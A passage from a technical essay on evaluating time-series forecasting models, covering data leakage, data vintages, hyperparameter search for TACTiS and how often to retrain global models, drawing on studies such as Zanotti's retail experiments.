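The remedy is to cut every series at the same calendar date, however many observations that leaves in each. Meyer and colleagues argue for such a global barrier, and also for treating hourly and daily versions of the same series as dependent. A modeller who cuts the hourly series at noon but keeps that day's total has kept the afternoon as well. The convention of splitting each series at its own end is still common. *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* (2020) introduces a collection of about 290,000 economic series and takes the last horizon of each one as its test set. Wherever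 those series end on different dates, the periods overlap. (A model that someone else has pretrained on such a collection raises the same problem in a form that the user can't fix by cutting the data.)

### Covariates known only afterwards

Many models use *covariates*, which are inputs other than the series itself. A utility might include temperature, because hot days raise demand. In the town's data, a model given day 10's actual temperature would have the heatwave in its inputs and might forecast something near 116. But at the close of day 9, the utility has only a weather forecast for day 10, which may be wrong.

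The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) uses the term feature leakage for giving a model information that no user would have had when making the forecast. This makes the model look more skilful than it is. The survey recommends reconstructing the data as they stood at each point in time. For weather, the modeller would use archived copies of the forecasts that the weather service had issued by each forecast origin. Without an archive, the modeller can leave temperature out, or use actual temperatures and report the result as the model's performance with a perfect weather forecast.

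Other covariates, such as weekdays, public holidays and prices that a shop has already fixed for the coming week, are safe to use because the firm knows them in advance. The price that customers paid after an unplanned discount on Thursday is not safe, because the shop did not know it in advance.

The model can train on actual past temperatures without breaking any ordering rule, because they are already known at τi. It may then rely too heavily on temperature, since the forecasts it receives in use are less accurate than the measurements it learned from. A backtest with archived forecasts will expose this weakness in the model.

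### Revised data

Economic statistics keep changing after publication. A statistics office publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP growth within weeks, then revises it several times as fuller data come in. The average revision, ignoring its direction, is more than one percentage point at an annual rate, according to earlier work cited in *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026). A one-point revision is half the growth rate of an economy growing at 2 per cent a year.

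If a tester downloads today's file and cuts it at January 2010, every timestamp is allowed, but the figures for late 2009 contain corrections made in 2010 or later. Carriero and colleagues call the result revision bias. To avoid it, the tester needs the *vintage* for each date, meaning the dataset as it stood then. *Does Data Vintage Matter for Forecasting?* (1999), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, presents a set of quarterly vintages and shows how revisions can affect forecasts.

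FRED-MD, the economic dataset in the TACTiS benchmark, has a vintage for every month since August 1999, available on the St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page. The Monash repository's file, *FRED-MD Dataset* (2020), contains only one snapshot, with 107 series already differenced and log-transformed. Neither the file's description nor its entry in the repository's paper, *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021), identifies the vintage, but it can be no later than 27 August 2020, when the file was published. *fev-bench* (2025), a newer benchmark, uses the August 2025 snapshot and notes that it differs from Monash's. Two papers can therefore report results on "FRED-MD" using different values for the same month.

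The TACTiS backtest on FRED-MD therefore trained its models on figures that no forecaster had at the time. All six competing models had this advantage, but their ranking may still be wrong. Pfarrhofer (2020), in *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, forecast inflation, interest rates and unemployment in the United States and the euro area, first with the vintage available each month and then with the final vintage cut off at the same dates. He had about 240 vintages for the United States. Forecasting was substantially harder with the vintages available at the time, and the ranking of the models changed. Larger models whose parameters drift over time were generally the least affected. This shows that giving every model the same revised data doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. His models all belong to one statistical family, so the result doesn't show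 that the neural networks in TACTiS would rank differently.

Vintages also account for reporting delays, which vary from series to series. The FRED-MD vintage for January 2000 contains data only up to December 1999. Some vintages have the latest oil price but not the latest inflation figure. Pfarrhofer fills in the missing values with the model's own estimates, and he standardises each vintage separately so that later corrections to the data can't affect the scaling.

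To run the three schedules with vintages, the team trains at τi on the newest vintage published by then and takes the context at τij from the newest vintage published by τij. A context update can therefore change old observations as well as add new ones. Retraining a large model on each vintage takes a lot of compute, which is part of the reason Carriero and colleagues built a small one, which they adapt to a new vintage in nine minutes.

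The team also has to decide which version of the outcome to score against. Pfarrhofer uses the final vintage, while Carriero and colleagues use one from about six months after the target date. Neither choice leaks future data into the forecast, because the outcome never reaches the model before the forecast is made. The choice depends on what the forecast is for: a trader who bets on the announcement needs the first published figure, while a central bank probably cares more about the revised one.

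First published figures cannot replace vintages, because they give the model worse data for older periods than a forecaster had at the time. *Meta-learning framework with applications to zero-shot time-series forecasting* builds its economic collection entirely from first published figures. This keeps out later corrections, but it also leaves out revisions that had already been published by the forecast date. A forecaster in January 2010, for example, would have had revised figures for most of 2009 and first estimates only for the latest months.

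### Cut-offs chosen after seeing the results

A tester can follow every rule so far and still get a flattering result. In the town's data, the four-day average won over six origins but lost at day 9 alone. Someone who computed both results and reported only the one from day 9 would have used future data to choose the origin, even though none of the forecasts used any.

Authors can also choose the number of rounds, the time between them and the date at which the training data begin. They have the same freedom with datasets. Meyer and colleagues cite Roque and colleagues (2025), who found that by picking just four favourable test datasets, an author could make 46 per cent of the models in their comparison look like the best available. Picking favourable dates should work in much the same way, but the size of that effect can't be inferred from the dataset result.

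The usual defence against picking good weeks is to fix the calendar by a rule before running anything. Drouin and colleagues come close to this by using consecutive Mondays ending as late as the data allow, which leaves little room for choice. If a tester has already seen some results, it helps to shift all the cut-offs by a few days or weeks and report how much the scores change.

A backtest's schedule cannot remove what the modeller already knows about the past. Anyone designing a backtest today knows that 2020 was an unusual year, and may choose inputs or a training window with that in mind. *fev-bench* describes a stricter alternative, prospective evaluation, in which forecasters submit their forecasts before the outcomes exist. The results then take months to arrive, and people run backtests to avoid that wait.

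## The hyperparameter search and how often to repeat it

Every neural network in the TACTiS backtest gets its hyperparameters from one search that ended at τ1. Poor hyperparameters would make the forecasts worse in all six rounds, and the protocol has no later step that could correct them. How much this matters depends on how well the search works and how quickly its results go out of date.

### How Drouin and colleagues choose a configuration

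In *TACTiS*, Drouin, Marcotte and Chapados evaluate each configuration on the last seven horizons before τ1. This window is one week for electricity and traffic, two weeks for the KDD Cup data, three and a half days for solar, and seven years for FRED-MD. The solar window is so short that a spell of odd weather could decide the settings for six weeks of tests. The FRED-MD window is so long that the candidates train on data that end seven years before τ1. The last retraining, five years after τ1, therefore uses settings that were compared by training on data at least twelve years old by then.

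The five runs of each configuration differ in their random start and sampling order. Drouin and colleagues discard a configuration if any run fails with a numerical or memory error, and compare the others by the worst of their five scores, reasoning that nobody would want unstable training in real use.

Here are two invented configurations, with lower scores being better:

| Configuration | Five scores | Mean | Median | Worst |
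|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020, 0.020, 0.021, 0.021, 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.021 | 0.038 |
| B | 0.025, 0.025, 0.026, 0.026, 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

A has the better mean and median, but the rule selects B. This makes sense because the team will retrain the model at every cut-off, apparently once each time, with no held-out data to reveal a bad run. If one run in five goes wrong, as with A, the chance of at least one bad model in six retrainings is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74 per cent. The drawback is that B is worse than A in most rounds and slightly worse on average.

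Five runs often miss rarer failures. A configuration that fails one time in ten has a 59 per cent chance of passing all five runs, and then a 47 per cent chance of failing at least once in six retrainings. The five runs also share one validation window, so the rule doesn't protect against a configuration that happens to suit that week.

### Training length after the search

The team retrains the model for as many epochs as the winning configuration's longest run in the search, which tends to be too many. That number includes the 20 epochs without improvement that triggered early stopping. In the search, the team then restored the parameters from the best epoch, but at retraining it keeps the final ones.

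If the winning configuration's five runs reached their best scores after 30, 35, 40, 45 and 70 epochs, they would have stopped 20 epochs later, at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 90. Retraining would then last 90 epochs, although the median run scored best after 40.

That may do no harm, because at retraining the model also learns from the validation window, and more data usually allows longer training. An epoch contains the same number of samples however long the history is, so the model sees each stretch of history less often as the data grow. But if the winning configuration overfits easily, it will look worse in the backtest than it would with early stopping. Retraining only up to the median best epoch, 40 in this example, would be a safer rule.

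Drouin and colleagues declared exceptions for their own model that show how closely hyperparameters and training length depend on each other. They widened one layer to 48, although the search had picked a width of 8 for electricity, traffic and FRED-MD, and 24 for the other two datasets. The search may have picked smaller widths because early stopping ended its runs during the model's long stall, before the benefit of a wider layer appeared.

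If so, the team chose the learning rate and the safeguards against overfitting under an epoch limit that it dropped at retraining. TACTiS still had the best average CRPS on FRED-MD, where it trained far beyond that limit, so the mismatch did no obvious damage. But a team that plans to train for three days at every cut-off should train the candidates in the search for that long too, if it can.

### Is Auto-ARIMA on the same schedule?

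The program chooses the model's form again at every fit. It was built for users who want no separate tuning step. Its guide on R-universe, a site for R packages, describes businesses that need forecasts for over a thousand product lines at least monthly and may have nobody trained to build the models.

Drouin and colleagues let Auto-ARIMA consider up to three recent values and three recent errors of a series, plus two seasonal terms of each kind. If a fit runs out of time or gives unusable forecasts, they fall back on a model with one past value, one past error and no seasonality. The setup of the exponential smoothing competitor, ETS, falls between those of Auto-ARIMA and the neural networks. For each dataset, they choose whether ETS has a trend and a seasonal pattern, and then fit its parameters to each series.

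Old hyperparameters are unlikely to explain why three of the four neural networks do poorly on FRED-MD, even though its last cut-off comes long after the search. Those three have a CRPS of 0.086 to 0.142, while the fourth, TACTiS, scores 0.048 with hyperparameters that also date from before τ1. The small size of the dataset seems a better explanation. Choosing the form again shows no clear benefit either, since Auto-ARIMA does so and scores 0.052, while ETS scores 0.050 with one form for all 107 series.

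To measure what Auto-ARIMA gains from its schedule, a tester would have to run it twice, once as usual and once keeping the model form chosen for each series at τ1 and re-estimating only the coefficients.

### Where to put the validation data

The last stretch before τ1 is only one possible place to score configurations. Suppose the utility has 100 weeks of history. It could use any of these designs:

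- Last block: train on weeks 1 to 90 and score on weeks 91 to 100.
- Growing window: train on weeks 1 to 40 and score on the next six, then train on weeks 1 to 46 and score on the next six, and so on.
- All later data: train on the same growing stretches, but score each model on everything that follows.
- Blocked folds: hide each run of ten weeks in turn and train on the other 90, including later ones.
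- Shuffled folds: do the same with ten weeks picked at random.

*A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) gives a theoretical argument that shuffled folds can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series only from its own past values, even though the model trains on weeks that come after the ones it is tested on. According to the summary in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series* (Schnaubelt, 2019), the series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time, and the model's errors must be uncorrelated. The errors can be uncorrelated when the inputs include every lag that matters.

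If the utility's formula includes all the right lags, its error in predicting Wednesday's demand is unrelated to its errors on Tuesday and Thursday, so training on those two days reveals nothing about Wednesday's error. If the modeller leaves out an important lag, errors on neighbouring days resemble each other, and a flexible model that has trained on Thursday can do better on Wednesday than it should.

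Real series often don't meet the first condition. Schnaubelt reports that a 2017 comparison by Cerqueira and colleagues found cross-validation acceptable on artificial stationary series, but found that designs that preserve time order did better on real ones. He then generated series whose behaviour changes in controlled ways to see when each design fails.

Each of his main tests uses 1,000 series of 10,000 observations. He applies a design to the first 80 per cent of a series, trains the model on all of that data, and measures its actual error on the last 20 per cent. The error is the share of the variation that the model fails to explain. The table gives the typical gap between the estimated and the actual error for a linear model, in percentage points (the square root of his mean squared gaps):

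| How the series behaves | Last 10% | All later data | Growing window | Blocked folds | Shuffled folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Its mean jumps | 10.4 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 10.6 | 16.1 |
| Past values slowly matter less | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| The effect of past values jumps | 8.5 | 9.5 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| The effect of past values rises and falls in cycles | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

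On stationary series, folds do best by a small margin because each model trains on 90 per cent of the available data. Folds do badly when the process drifts away and doesn't return, because the newest data are then the best guide. They do better when the process moves in cycles, because older data become relevant again.

The best design also depends on how fast the series changes. Schnaubelt let the coefficients on past values shrink at different rates. When they lost less than about 6 per cent of their size over the whole series, the designs with several splits performed about equally well. The forward designs were best for losses between 6 and 18 per cent, and the last block was best for larger losses. With a 10 per cent loss, folds were better only for histories shorter than about 2,000 observations, where extra training data matters more.

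A search only has to rank configurations, which is easier than the task in these tests. If shuffled folds understate every configuration's error by three points, the ranking stays the same. But it can change if they understate some errors more than others, and Schnaubelt's test on real stock data suggests that they do. He predicted which shares in the S&P 500 index would do better than the median share that day. Shuffled folds understated the error rate of a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) by 0.89 percentage points, but that of a linear model by only 0.50. Scoring on all later data understated them by 0.17 and 0.19 respectively. Shuffled folds would therefore have biased the comparison towards the random forest by about 0.4 points, which is large in a field where, as he notes, models are typically right about 54 per cent of the time, four points better than guessing.

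Forward splits are the safer default for a hyperparameter search. They leave a little less data for training, but I would rather accept that than a bias that depends on the model.

The obstacle is computation, since ten splits would raise the TACTiS search from 250 trainings per model and dataset to 2,500. The search could instead keep the five runs per configuration, but end each run's training data at a different earlier date and score the run on the seven horizons that follow. This would still take 250 trainings, and the worst of the five scores would reflect unlucky weeks as well as unlucky runs.

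Lausser, Vuolo and Zagst (2026), in *Data-Driven Duration Management*, go further and include the retraining schedule in the search. They forecast government bond yields with neural networks that they retrain from scratch every two years and update weekly with one pass over the new data. To choose hyperparameters, they run this routine over 2005 to 2014, which tests each configuration under the schedule they will use later. In the final stage of selection, they divide those ten years into five equal periods and add a penalty for large errors in each, to discourage settings that do well on average but fail badly in one period.

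They then test the chosen settings from December 2014 to February 2025 without another search. The design's one flaw is that they picked the validation years partly because market conditions resembled those of the test years, which nobody could have known in 2014.

### What re-tuning gains

A second search will usually change the settings even if nothing about the series has changed. Suppose all 50 configurations are equally good. Each then has the same chance of getting the best score on the new validation window, so the search picks the old winner again only one time in 50. In the other 49 cases the team switches for no gain, and its forecasts may shift as a result. Re-tuning helps only when the best settings have changed enough to be detected despite the noise in the validation scores.

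Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), in *On the update frequency of univariate forecasting models*, tested how much updating is worthwhile for a family of conventional statistical models, using two large datasets, one of monthly and one of daily series. The usual practice is to choose each model's form again and re-estimate its parameters at every review period. In exponential smoothing, for example, the form includes whether there is a trend or a seasonal pattern, and the parameters include the weights that set how quickly old observations lose influence. Spiliotis and Petropoulos compared this full update with several lighter schedules, including no updating.

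The schedules in between, which re-estimated certain parameters without necessarily choosing the model's form again, could match or beat the accuracy of full updating with significantly less computation. The results were similar for popular machine-learning methods, and for other ways of training the models or speeding up the fitting. The researchers also argue that constant updating makes forecasts needlessly unstable, which matters to manufacturers and retailers who plan around them.

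This is the most direct support for the TACTiS schedule, because it separates the choice of form from the estimation of parameters. It may not fully apply to global models, however. A single short series contains little evidence about which form is best, so choosing again adds a lot of noise. A search for a global model can draw on hundreds of series, which should make its choice more stable and repeating the search less risky.

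Most of the evidence for repeating the search comes from classification. In *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data*, Celik and Vanschoren (2020) tested three programs that search over whole pipelines (the preprocessing, the type of model and its hyperparameters). They used 4 real and 15 artificial data streams in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes over time. When a detector signalled a change, one strategy retrained the old pipeline on recent data and another ran a new search with a one-hour limit.

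Celik and Vanschoren found that a model they never updated failed completely after a sudden change in an artificial data stream. For GAMA, a program that searches by evolution, retraining the old pipeline was enough and led to faster recovery than a new search from scratch. On flight delays, where changes are frequent, retraining alone was clearly worse than searching again. On a smaller stream of electricity prices, new searches worked well for GAMA but often made Auto-sklearn and H2O less accurate. They conclude that retraining alone works well if the changes are not too large and the retraining is frequent enough.

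Their design probably favours new searches somewhat. The first search uses a single batch of 1,000 examples, while later ones can use the latest three batches, so some of the improvement may come from having more data. The strategies also didn't act equally often. With GAMA, new searches caused larger swings in accuracy, which set off the detector more often and led to more searches. In one passage they credit re-optimised pipelines with clear gains on the artificial streams, but they attribute the result to the strategy they had defined as retraining only, so the claim is hard to interpret. An earlier study of the same problem, *Towards AutoML in the presence of Drift* (2019), describes its results as "far from being conclusive".

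When Celik and Vanschoren cut the time allowed for each search from an hour to as little as a minute, most programs lost little accuracy, though the loss was more noticeable on streams with many inputs. A firm that wants to re-tune may therefore not need to repeat its original search in full.

### Re-tuning from stored errors

Forecasters can also re-tune without a separate search. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata*, forecast British inflation with boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before it. Every month they choose from 49 combinations of two hyperparameters, taking the one whose forecasts had the lowest average error over the latest 48 months for which inflation is already known. Each of those forecasts uses only data from before its own origin.

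Re-tuning naively would mean refitting each of the 49 hyperparameter combinations 48 times at every forecast origin. Chen and colleagues instead fit each combination once a month, store its forecasts, and record each error when the outcome arrives. They can then re-tune by comparing the combinations' average recorded errors. For one-month-ahead forecasts over their 215 test months, this takes about 13,000 fits instead of roughly 506,000.

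Even monthly re-tuning reacts slowly when the horizon is long. For a forecast 24 months ahead, the newest error the team can use comes from a forecast made two years ago, and the oldest from one made almost six years ago. A change in the best settings would take years to show up in the averages.

Chen and colleagues re-tune all their main competing models in the same way, so comparing those models can't show what the re-tuning added. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) has two schedules. One keeps the hyperparameters and the model's weights fixed throughout the test period, and the other chooses the hyperparameters again every day on a rolling window. Because the second schedule also trains on newer data, a difference in accuracy could come from retraining, re-tuning or both.

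A cleaner experiment would keep the retraining dates the same and change only the settings. For TACTiS, the team could retrain all 50 configurations at each of the six cut-offs and choose among them by their stored errors. This would take 300 trainings on top of the original 250, compared with 1,500 for a full search at every cut-off. But each configuration would have only one run per cut-off, so the team would lose the protection of the worst-of-five rule.

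Following only the five best configurations would take even less computation, though it would still require 30 retrainings instead of 6. If the original winner is still near the top in the last round, a new search would probably improve little. The test can miss a configuration that was mediocre before τ1 and has since become the best. It also needs a backtest that covers a long period and has many forecast dates. The electricity backtest is too short, and the FRED-MD one has too few forecasts.

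## Periodic retraining and what it gains

A backtest on the TACTiS pattern keeps the same hyperparameters throughout but replaces the parameters at every training cut-off. The team hopes this will improve accuracy, but each replacement takes computing time and changes the forecasts, sometimes purely by chance. In the most comprehensive test of global models so far, which used retail sales, retraining often improved accuracy very little.

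### What changes at a cut-off

Most of the training data at each cut-off were also used at the previous one. If a utility has two years of daily history and retrains weekly on an expanding window, it adds 7 days to about 730, so 99 per cent of the data are old.

The choice of window affects how well rounds can be compared. With an expanding window, later models train on more data, so if the error falls between the first round and the sixth, either the extra history helped or the later periods were easier to forecast. The extra history is only five weeks in the TACTiS electricity backtest, but five years in the FRED-MD one. A sliding window keeps the amount of training data constant, so extra history can't explain a fall in error.

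Forecasters use sliding windows of different lengths. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) uses 364 days, because earlier work found that about a year was the best single choice for electricity prices. *Regularization for electricity price forecasting* (2024) uses 728 days, after limited tests against three shorter windows. The length is a hyperparameter, so in a backtest it should be chosen using data from before τ1.

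A compromise between the two windows is to keep the whole history but give older observations less weight. One model in *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) does this by halving an observation's weight for every 180 days of age, so a year-old observation counts about a quarter as much as a new one. The total weight never exceeds that of about 260 new days, however long the history grows.

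### Starting from scratch or from the last model

The town's weighted-sum formula has one set of values for a, b and c that fits the data best, so training gives the same result wherever it starts. A neural network starts from random parameter values and adjusts them step by step, and two training runs on identical data usually end with different parameters.

*Full retraining* starts from new random parameters. A *warm start* begins with θi−1, the parameters from the previous round, and continues training on the updated data. It usually takes fewer steps, and successive models tend to resemble each other, so the forecasts jump less at each cut-off.

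A warm start has the drawback of making each round depend on the earlier ones. If the second training goes wrong, the third starts from a bad model. By the sixth round the network has been trained six times, so it differs from the first model in training time as well as data. With a sliding window, it may still reflect data that the window has dropped. None of this is leakage, since every earlier model learned only from earlier data. But the team can't run the rounds in parallel, and it can't reuse a training length chosen for networks that start from random numbers, such as the one from the TACTiS search. Some teams combine the two methods, as Lausser, Vuolo and Zagst do in their bond-yield forecasts.

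Full retraining keeps the rounds separate, but each round's result then depends partly on chance. Suppose that one training in ten goes wrong and doubles the error until the next retraining. With weekly retraining, about five rounds a year will be bad, and the year's average error will be about 10 per cent above that of a good model. If the team trains only once, it has a nine in ten chance of having a good model all year, and otherwise has a bad one all year. Both schedules have the same expected error, but a single run of the experiment will probably show an error about 9 per cent lower without retraining.

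Fixing the random seed makes a backtest repeatable but doesn't remove the effect of luck in training, because the same seed can give a good network on one week's data and a poor one on the next. Training several networks at each cut-off and averaging their scores would reduce that effect but take several times as much computation.

### Zanotti's retail experiment

Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, varied the retraining interval and kept the rest of the procedure the same. (The journal version is called *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting*.) He used sales data from two forecasting competitions:

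| | M5 | VN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 28,298, daily | 15,053, weekly |
| Source | Ten Walmart stores, 2011–2016 | 46 mostly online retailers, 2020–2024 |
| Test period | 364 days | 52 weeks |
| Horizon | 28 days | 13 weeks |
| Retraining interval | 7, 14, 21, 30, 60, 90, 120, 150, 180 or 364 days | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 13, 26 or 52 weeks |

The longest interval in each list means training only once. The training window expands. Weekly retraining is the baseline for both datasets.

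The ten models are linear regression, a random forest, three kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and five neural networks. Two of the networks, N-BEATSx and N-HiTS, were built for forecasting. The others are a plain feedforward network (MLP), a recurrent one (LSTM) and a convolutional one (TCN). The random forest and the LSTM required too much computation to run on M5, so the results for that dataset cover the other eight models.

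Zanotti measures point accuracy by the root mean squared error, scaled by the typical error of a naive forecast on the training data. For probabilistic accuracy, he uses the quantile loss. If y is the outcome and ŷ is the forecast of quantile q, the loss is

q × (y − ŷ) if y ≥ ŷ, and (1 − q) × (ŷ − y) otherwise

Suppose the forecast 90 per cent quantile for a shop is 120 units, meaning that sales should stay below 120 nine times in ten. The loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 if sales are 130, but only 0.1 × 10 = 1 if they are 110. Zanotti averages this loss over 14 quantiles and scales it too.

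The next table gives the percentage changes on M5 when the firm retrains every 30 days or never instead of weekly. They come from his published scores, and a positive change in error or loss means worse forecasts.

| Model | Point error, 30 days | Point error, never | Quantile loss, 30 days | Quantile loss, never | Computing time, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +2.2 | −71 |
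| XGBoost | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +3.7 | −71 |
| LightGBM | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −70 |
| CatBoost | +1.4 | +1.1 | −2.1 | −3.5 | −72 |
| MLP | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1.1 | +5.3 | −31 |
| TCN | −0.1 | −0.5 | +1.1 | +4.4 | −25 |
| N-BEATSx | +1.1 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.3 | −36 |
| N-HiTS | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +4.5 | −38 |

Seven of the eight models produce point forecasts that are at least as accurate after a year without retraining as with weekly retraining, and Zanotti finds no statistically significant difference between the schedules. The quantile loss rises for every model except CatBoost, but by less than 3 per cent with 30-day retraining and by at most 5.3 per cent without retraining.

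On VN1, less retraining often improves the point forecasts. Without retraining, the error falls by 6 per cent for the MLP and by 15 per cent for N-BEATSx and N-HiTS. The largest increase in error is just under 6 per cent, for LightGBM retrained every eight weeks. The effect on quantile loss is less consistent. Without retraining, the loss falls by 12 to 13 per cent for N-BEATSx and N-HiTS, but rises by 9 per cent for the random forest and by 12 to 13 per cent for the LSTM and the TCN.

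Zanotti puts the saving from monthly retraining at about 75 per cent of computing time. In his tables, the saving is 70 to 72 per cent for the regression and tree models on M5, and 61 to 75 per cent across all ten models on VN1. The saving is smaller for the networks on M5 because forecasting takes up most of their computing time. The MLP's times imply that it takes about 136 seconds to train each time and 10,500 seconds to produce the year's forecasts, so never retraining it would save only 39 per cent.

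Zanotti estimates what a year of forecasts would cost a retailer about the size of Walmart, with 200,000 products in 5,000 stores and computing at $3.50 an hour. For daily data, the average cost across the models is $755,000 with weekly retraining, $380,000 with retraining every 30 days and $270,000 with no retraining. For weekly data, the average falls from $259,000 with weekly retraining to $70,000 with retraining every four weeks, though the random forest, at $1.6 million with weekly retraining, inflates the $259,000 average.

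### Old models or old intervals?

On M5, the models' point forecasts stay accurate without retraining, but their quantile forecasts get worse. This may be because of how Zanotti builds the quantiles. His models produce point forecasts, and he adds prediction intervals by *conformal inference*, which sets their width from the errors on a held-out stretch of data. If he recomputes the intervals only at retraining, a model that isn't retrained keeps intervals based on old errors.

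This shows most clearly in VN1, where the LSTM's point error is 1.960 under all ten schedules but its quantile loss rises from 0.892 to 1.003 without retraining. Since its point accuracy doesn't change, outdated intervals are the likely cause. If so, a firm could avoid much of the increase by recomputing the intervals from recent errors, without retraining the model.

This wouldn't work for a model like TACTiS, which learns the whole distribution through its parameters. Infrequent retraining might harm its uncertainty estimates either more or less. Zanotti didn't test transformers and names them as a subject for future work.

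### Reasons for caution

We can't learn much about retraining from some of the models because they forecast so badly. The TCN, like another of the networks, has a point error of 1.960 on VN1 at all ten retraining intervals, so the two are probably making almost the same forecast, perhaps close to zero for every product. Retraining can't improve such a model much, whether or not sales have changed. Linear regression and CatBoost have errors above 5 on the same data, compared with about 1.5 for the MLP. Zanotti suggests that the poorer results on VN1 may be due partly to a lack of proven hyperparameters.

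Luck in training could also affect the results, because he doesn't report repeating the schedules with different random starts. The M5 scores contain jumps that the schedules don't explain. N-BEATSx has an error of 0.797 with retraining every 21 days, 0.807 every 30 days and 0.798 every 60 days. For most of the models, this jump is larger than the difference between weekly retraining and none. If one bad training caused the 0.807, the error in the month after that training would have been about 15 per cent higher than usual. The large improvements on VN1 could also come partly from luck in the first training, since the schedule without retraining depends on that training alone.

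The hyperparameters may have been chosen using data from the test year. Zanotti didn't re-tune them at each cut-off, because of the computation required and because he expected little change. For M5 he used settings from leading competition entries, which had to forecast only the final 28 days. He doesn't give the dates of his test year, but if it is the last 364 days of the file, the entrants had the first 336 of those days when they chose their settings. Every schedule, including the one that never retrains, would then benefit from information about the test year, which could make old models look better than they would have been in real use.

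Zanotti also looks for the best retraining interval for each series. For point forecasts, it is about three to four weeks on M5 and eight to ten weeks on VN1. For quantiles, it is about two weeks on M5 and four on VN1. But he chooses these intervals using the test data, from ten scores that often differ only in the third decimal place. A fair test would choose the intervals in one year and apply them in the next. A retailer would also struggle to use a different interval for each series, because retraining a global model for one product changes the forecasts for every other.

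Finally, Zanotti describes both datasets as free of strong trends or changes in how demand behaves, and warns that this won't be true everywhere. VN1 includes 2020, but the test year can't begin before 2023 because each series needs about three years of training data first. The experiment shows that retraining adds little when demand is stable. This result is still useful because firms often can't tell in advance how much new data will help.

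### Forecasts that keep changing

Retraining can create extra work even when it leaves accuracy unchanged. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 for next Friday, orders stock, retrains the model overnight and then forecasts 110. The shop may have to change its order, and its supplier may have to change production. If the next retraining brings the forecast back to 100, those changes will have been unnecessary.

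*Vertical stability* means that forecasts for the same date stay similar as the forecast origin moves forward. *Horizontal stability* means that forecasts from one origin change smoothly from one future date to the next. A companion study, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025), measures vertical stability by dividing the change between two successive forecasts by their average. For example, a change from 100 to 110 gives 10/105, or about 0.095. The study uses the M5 and VN1 data again and adds 2,557 daily series from the M4 competition.

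Zanotti concludes that retraining less often usually makes forecasts more stable or leaves their stability unchanged. On M5, however, only two of the eight global models become much more stable with monthly retraining. The TCN's average change falls from 0.497 to 0.086, and CatBoost's from 0.120 to 0.039. For LightGBM it barely moves, and for the MLP it rises slightly, from 0.499 to 0.519.

Some of the largest gains may also have no practical value. On VN1, monthly retraining reduces the average change in the LSTM's forecasts from 0.557 to 0.126, while its point error stays at 1.960. If this model forecasts almost nothing for every product, a move from 0.01 to 0.02 units counts as a 67 per cent change but makes no practical difference to a shop. Zanotti's measure for probabilistic forecasts avoids this problem. It is the quantile loss with the previous forecast in place of the outcome, scaled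 by how much sales normally vary. The LSTM improves only from 0.242 to 0.235 on that measure.

He recommends retraining every 21 to 30 days for daily data and at intervals of up to eight weeks for weekly data. A firm that wants steadier forecasts can also adjust the forecasts themselves. Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2025), in *On forecast stability*, use linear interpolation to blend the old forecast with the new one. For the shop, a halfway blend would be 105. On some of their four datasets, the method made forecasts steadier and more accurate, and on the others it made them much steadier but slightly less accurate. It works with any model, so the firm can choose its retraining schedule separately.

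A perfectly stable forecast can still be inaccurate. On M4, Zanotti also tested two local models, automatic exponential smoothing and automatic ARIMA. Without refitting, their errors more than tripled, from 1.606 to 5.449 for exponential smoothing and from 1.621 to 5.674 for ARIMA. The error of linear regression, which was trained on all the series together, rose only from 1.578 to 1.584.

He attributes this difference to learning across series. A simpler explanation is that the local models stopped receiving new data. Their average forecast change fell to 0.000, so new observations no longer affected their forecasts for a given date. The regression's forecasts kept changing without retraining because it still received recent values as context. To test his explanation, he would have to give the local models the latest observations without changing their parameters.

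### Averaging several models

A firm that combines several models has to retrain all of them. Zanotti's third study, *The cost of ensembling*, averages the forecasts of two to five of the same global models. Four of the ensembles use the most accurate models and four use the fastest.

Retraining matters about as little for these averages as for single models. The point errors of the accuracy-based ensembles hardly change on M5, even without retraining, while those of the fast ensembles rise by less than 2 per cent on M5 and less than 3 per cent on VN1. The quantile loss of the accuracy-based ensembles rises by up to 4 per cent on M5. For the large retailer, the average cost falls from about $2.25 million with weekly retraining to about $500,000 with none.

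It is less clear that the ensembles justify their extra computing time. On M5, XGBoost alone has a point error of 0.739, while the average of the two most accurate models has an error of 0.741 and takes almost four times as long to compute. On VN1, the two-model average is more accurate, with an error of 1.478 against 1.554 for the best single model. But Zanotti chose the members after seeing their test results, so a firm choosing in advance might do worse. Ensembles could still suit a firm that retrains often, because one bad training run would affect only part of the average.

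### When the series changes

Retraining should help most when the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. A change in the level of the series is often less serious, because a context update can deal with most of it. The town's formula was

tomorrow's demand = 10 + 0.6 × (today's demand) + 0.3 × (demand a week before tomorrow)

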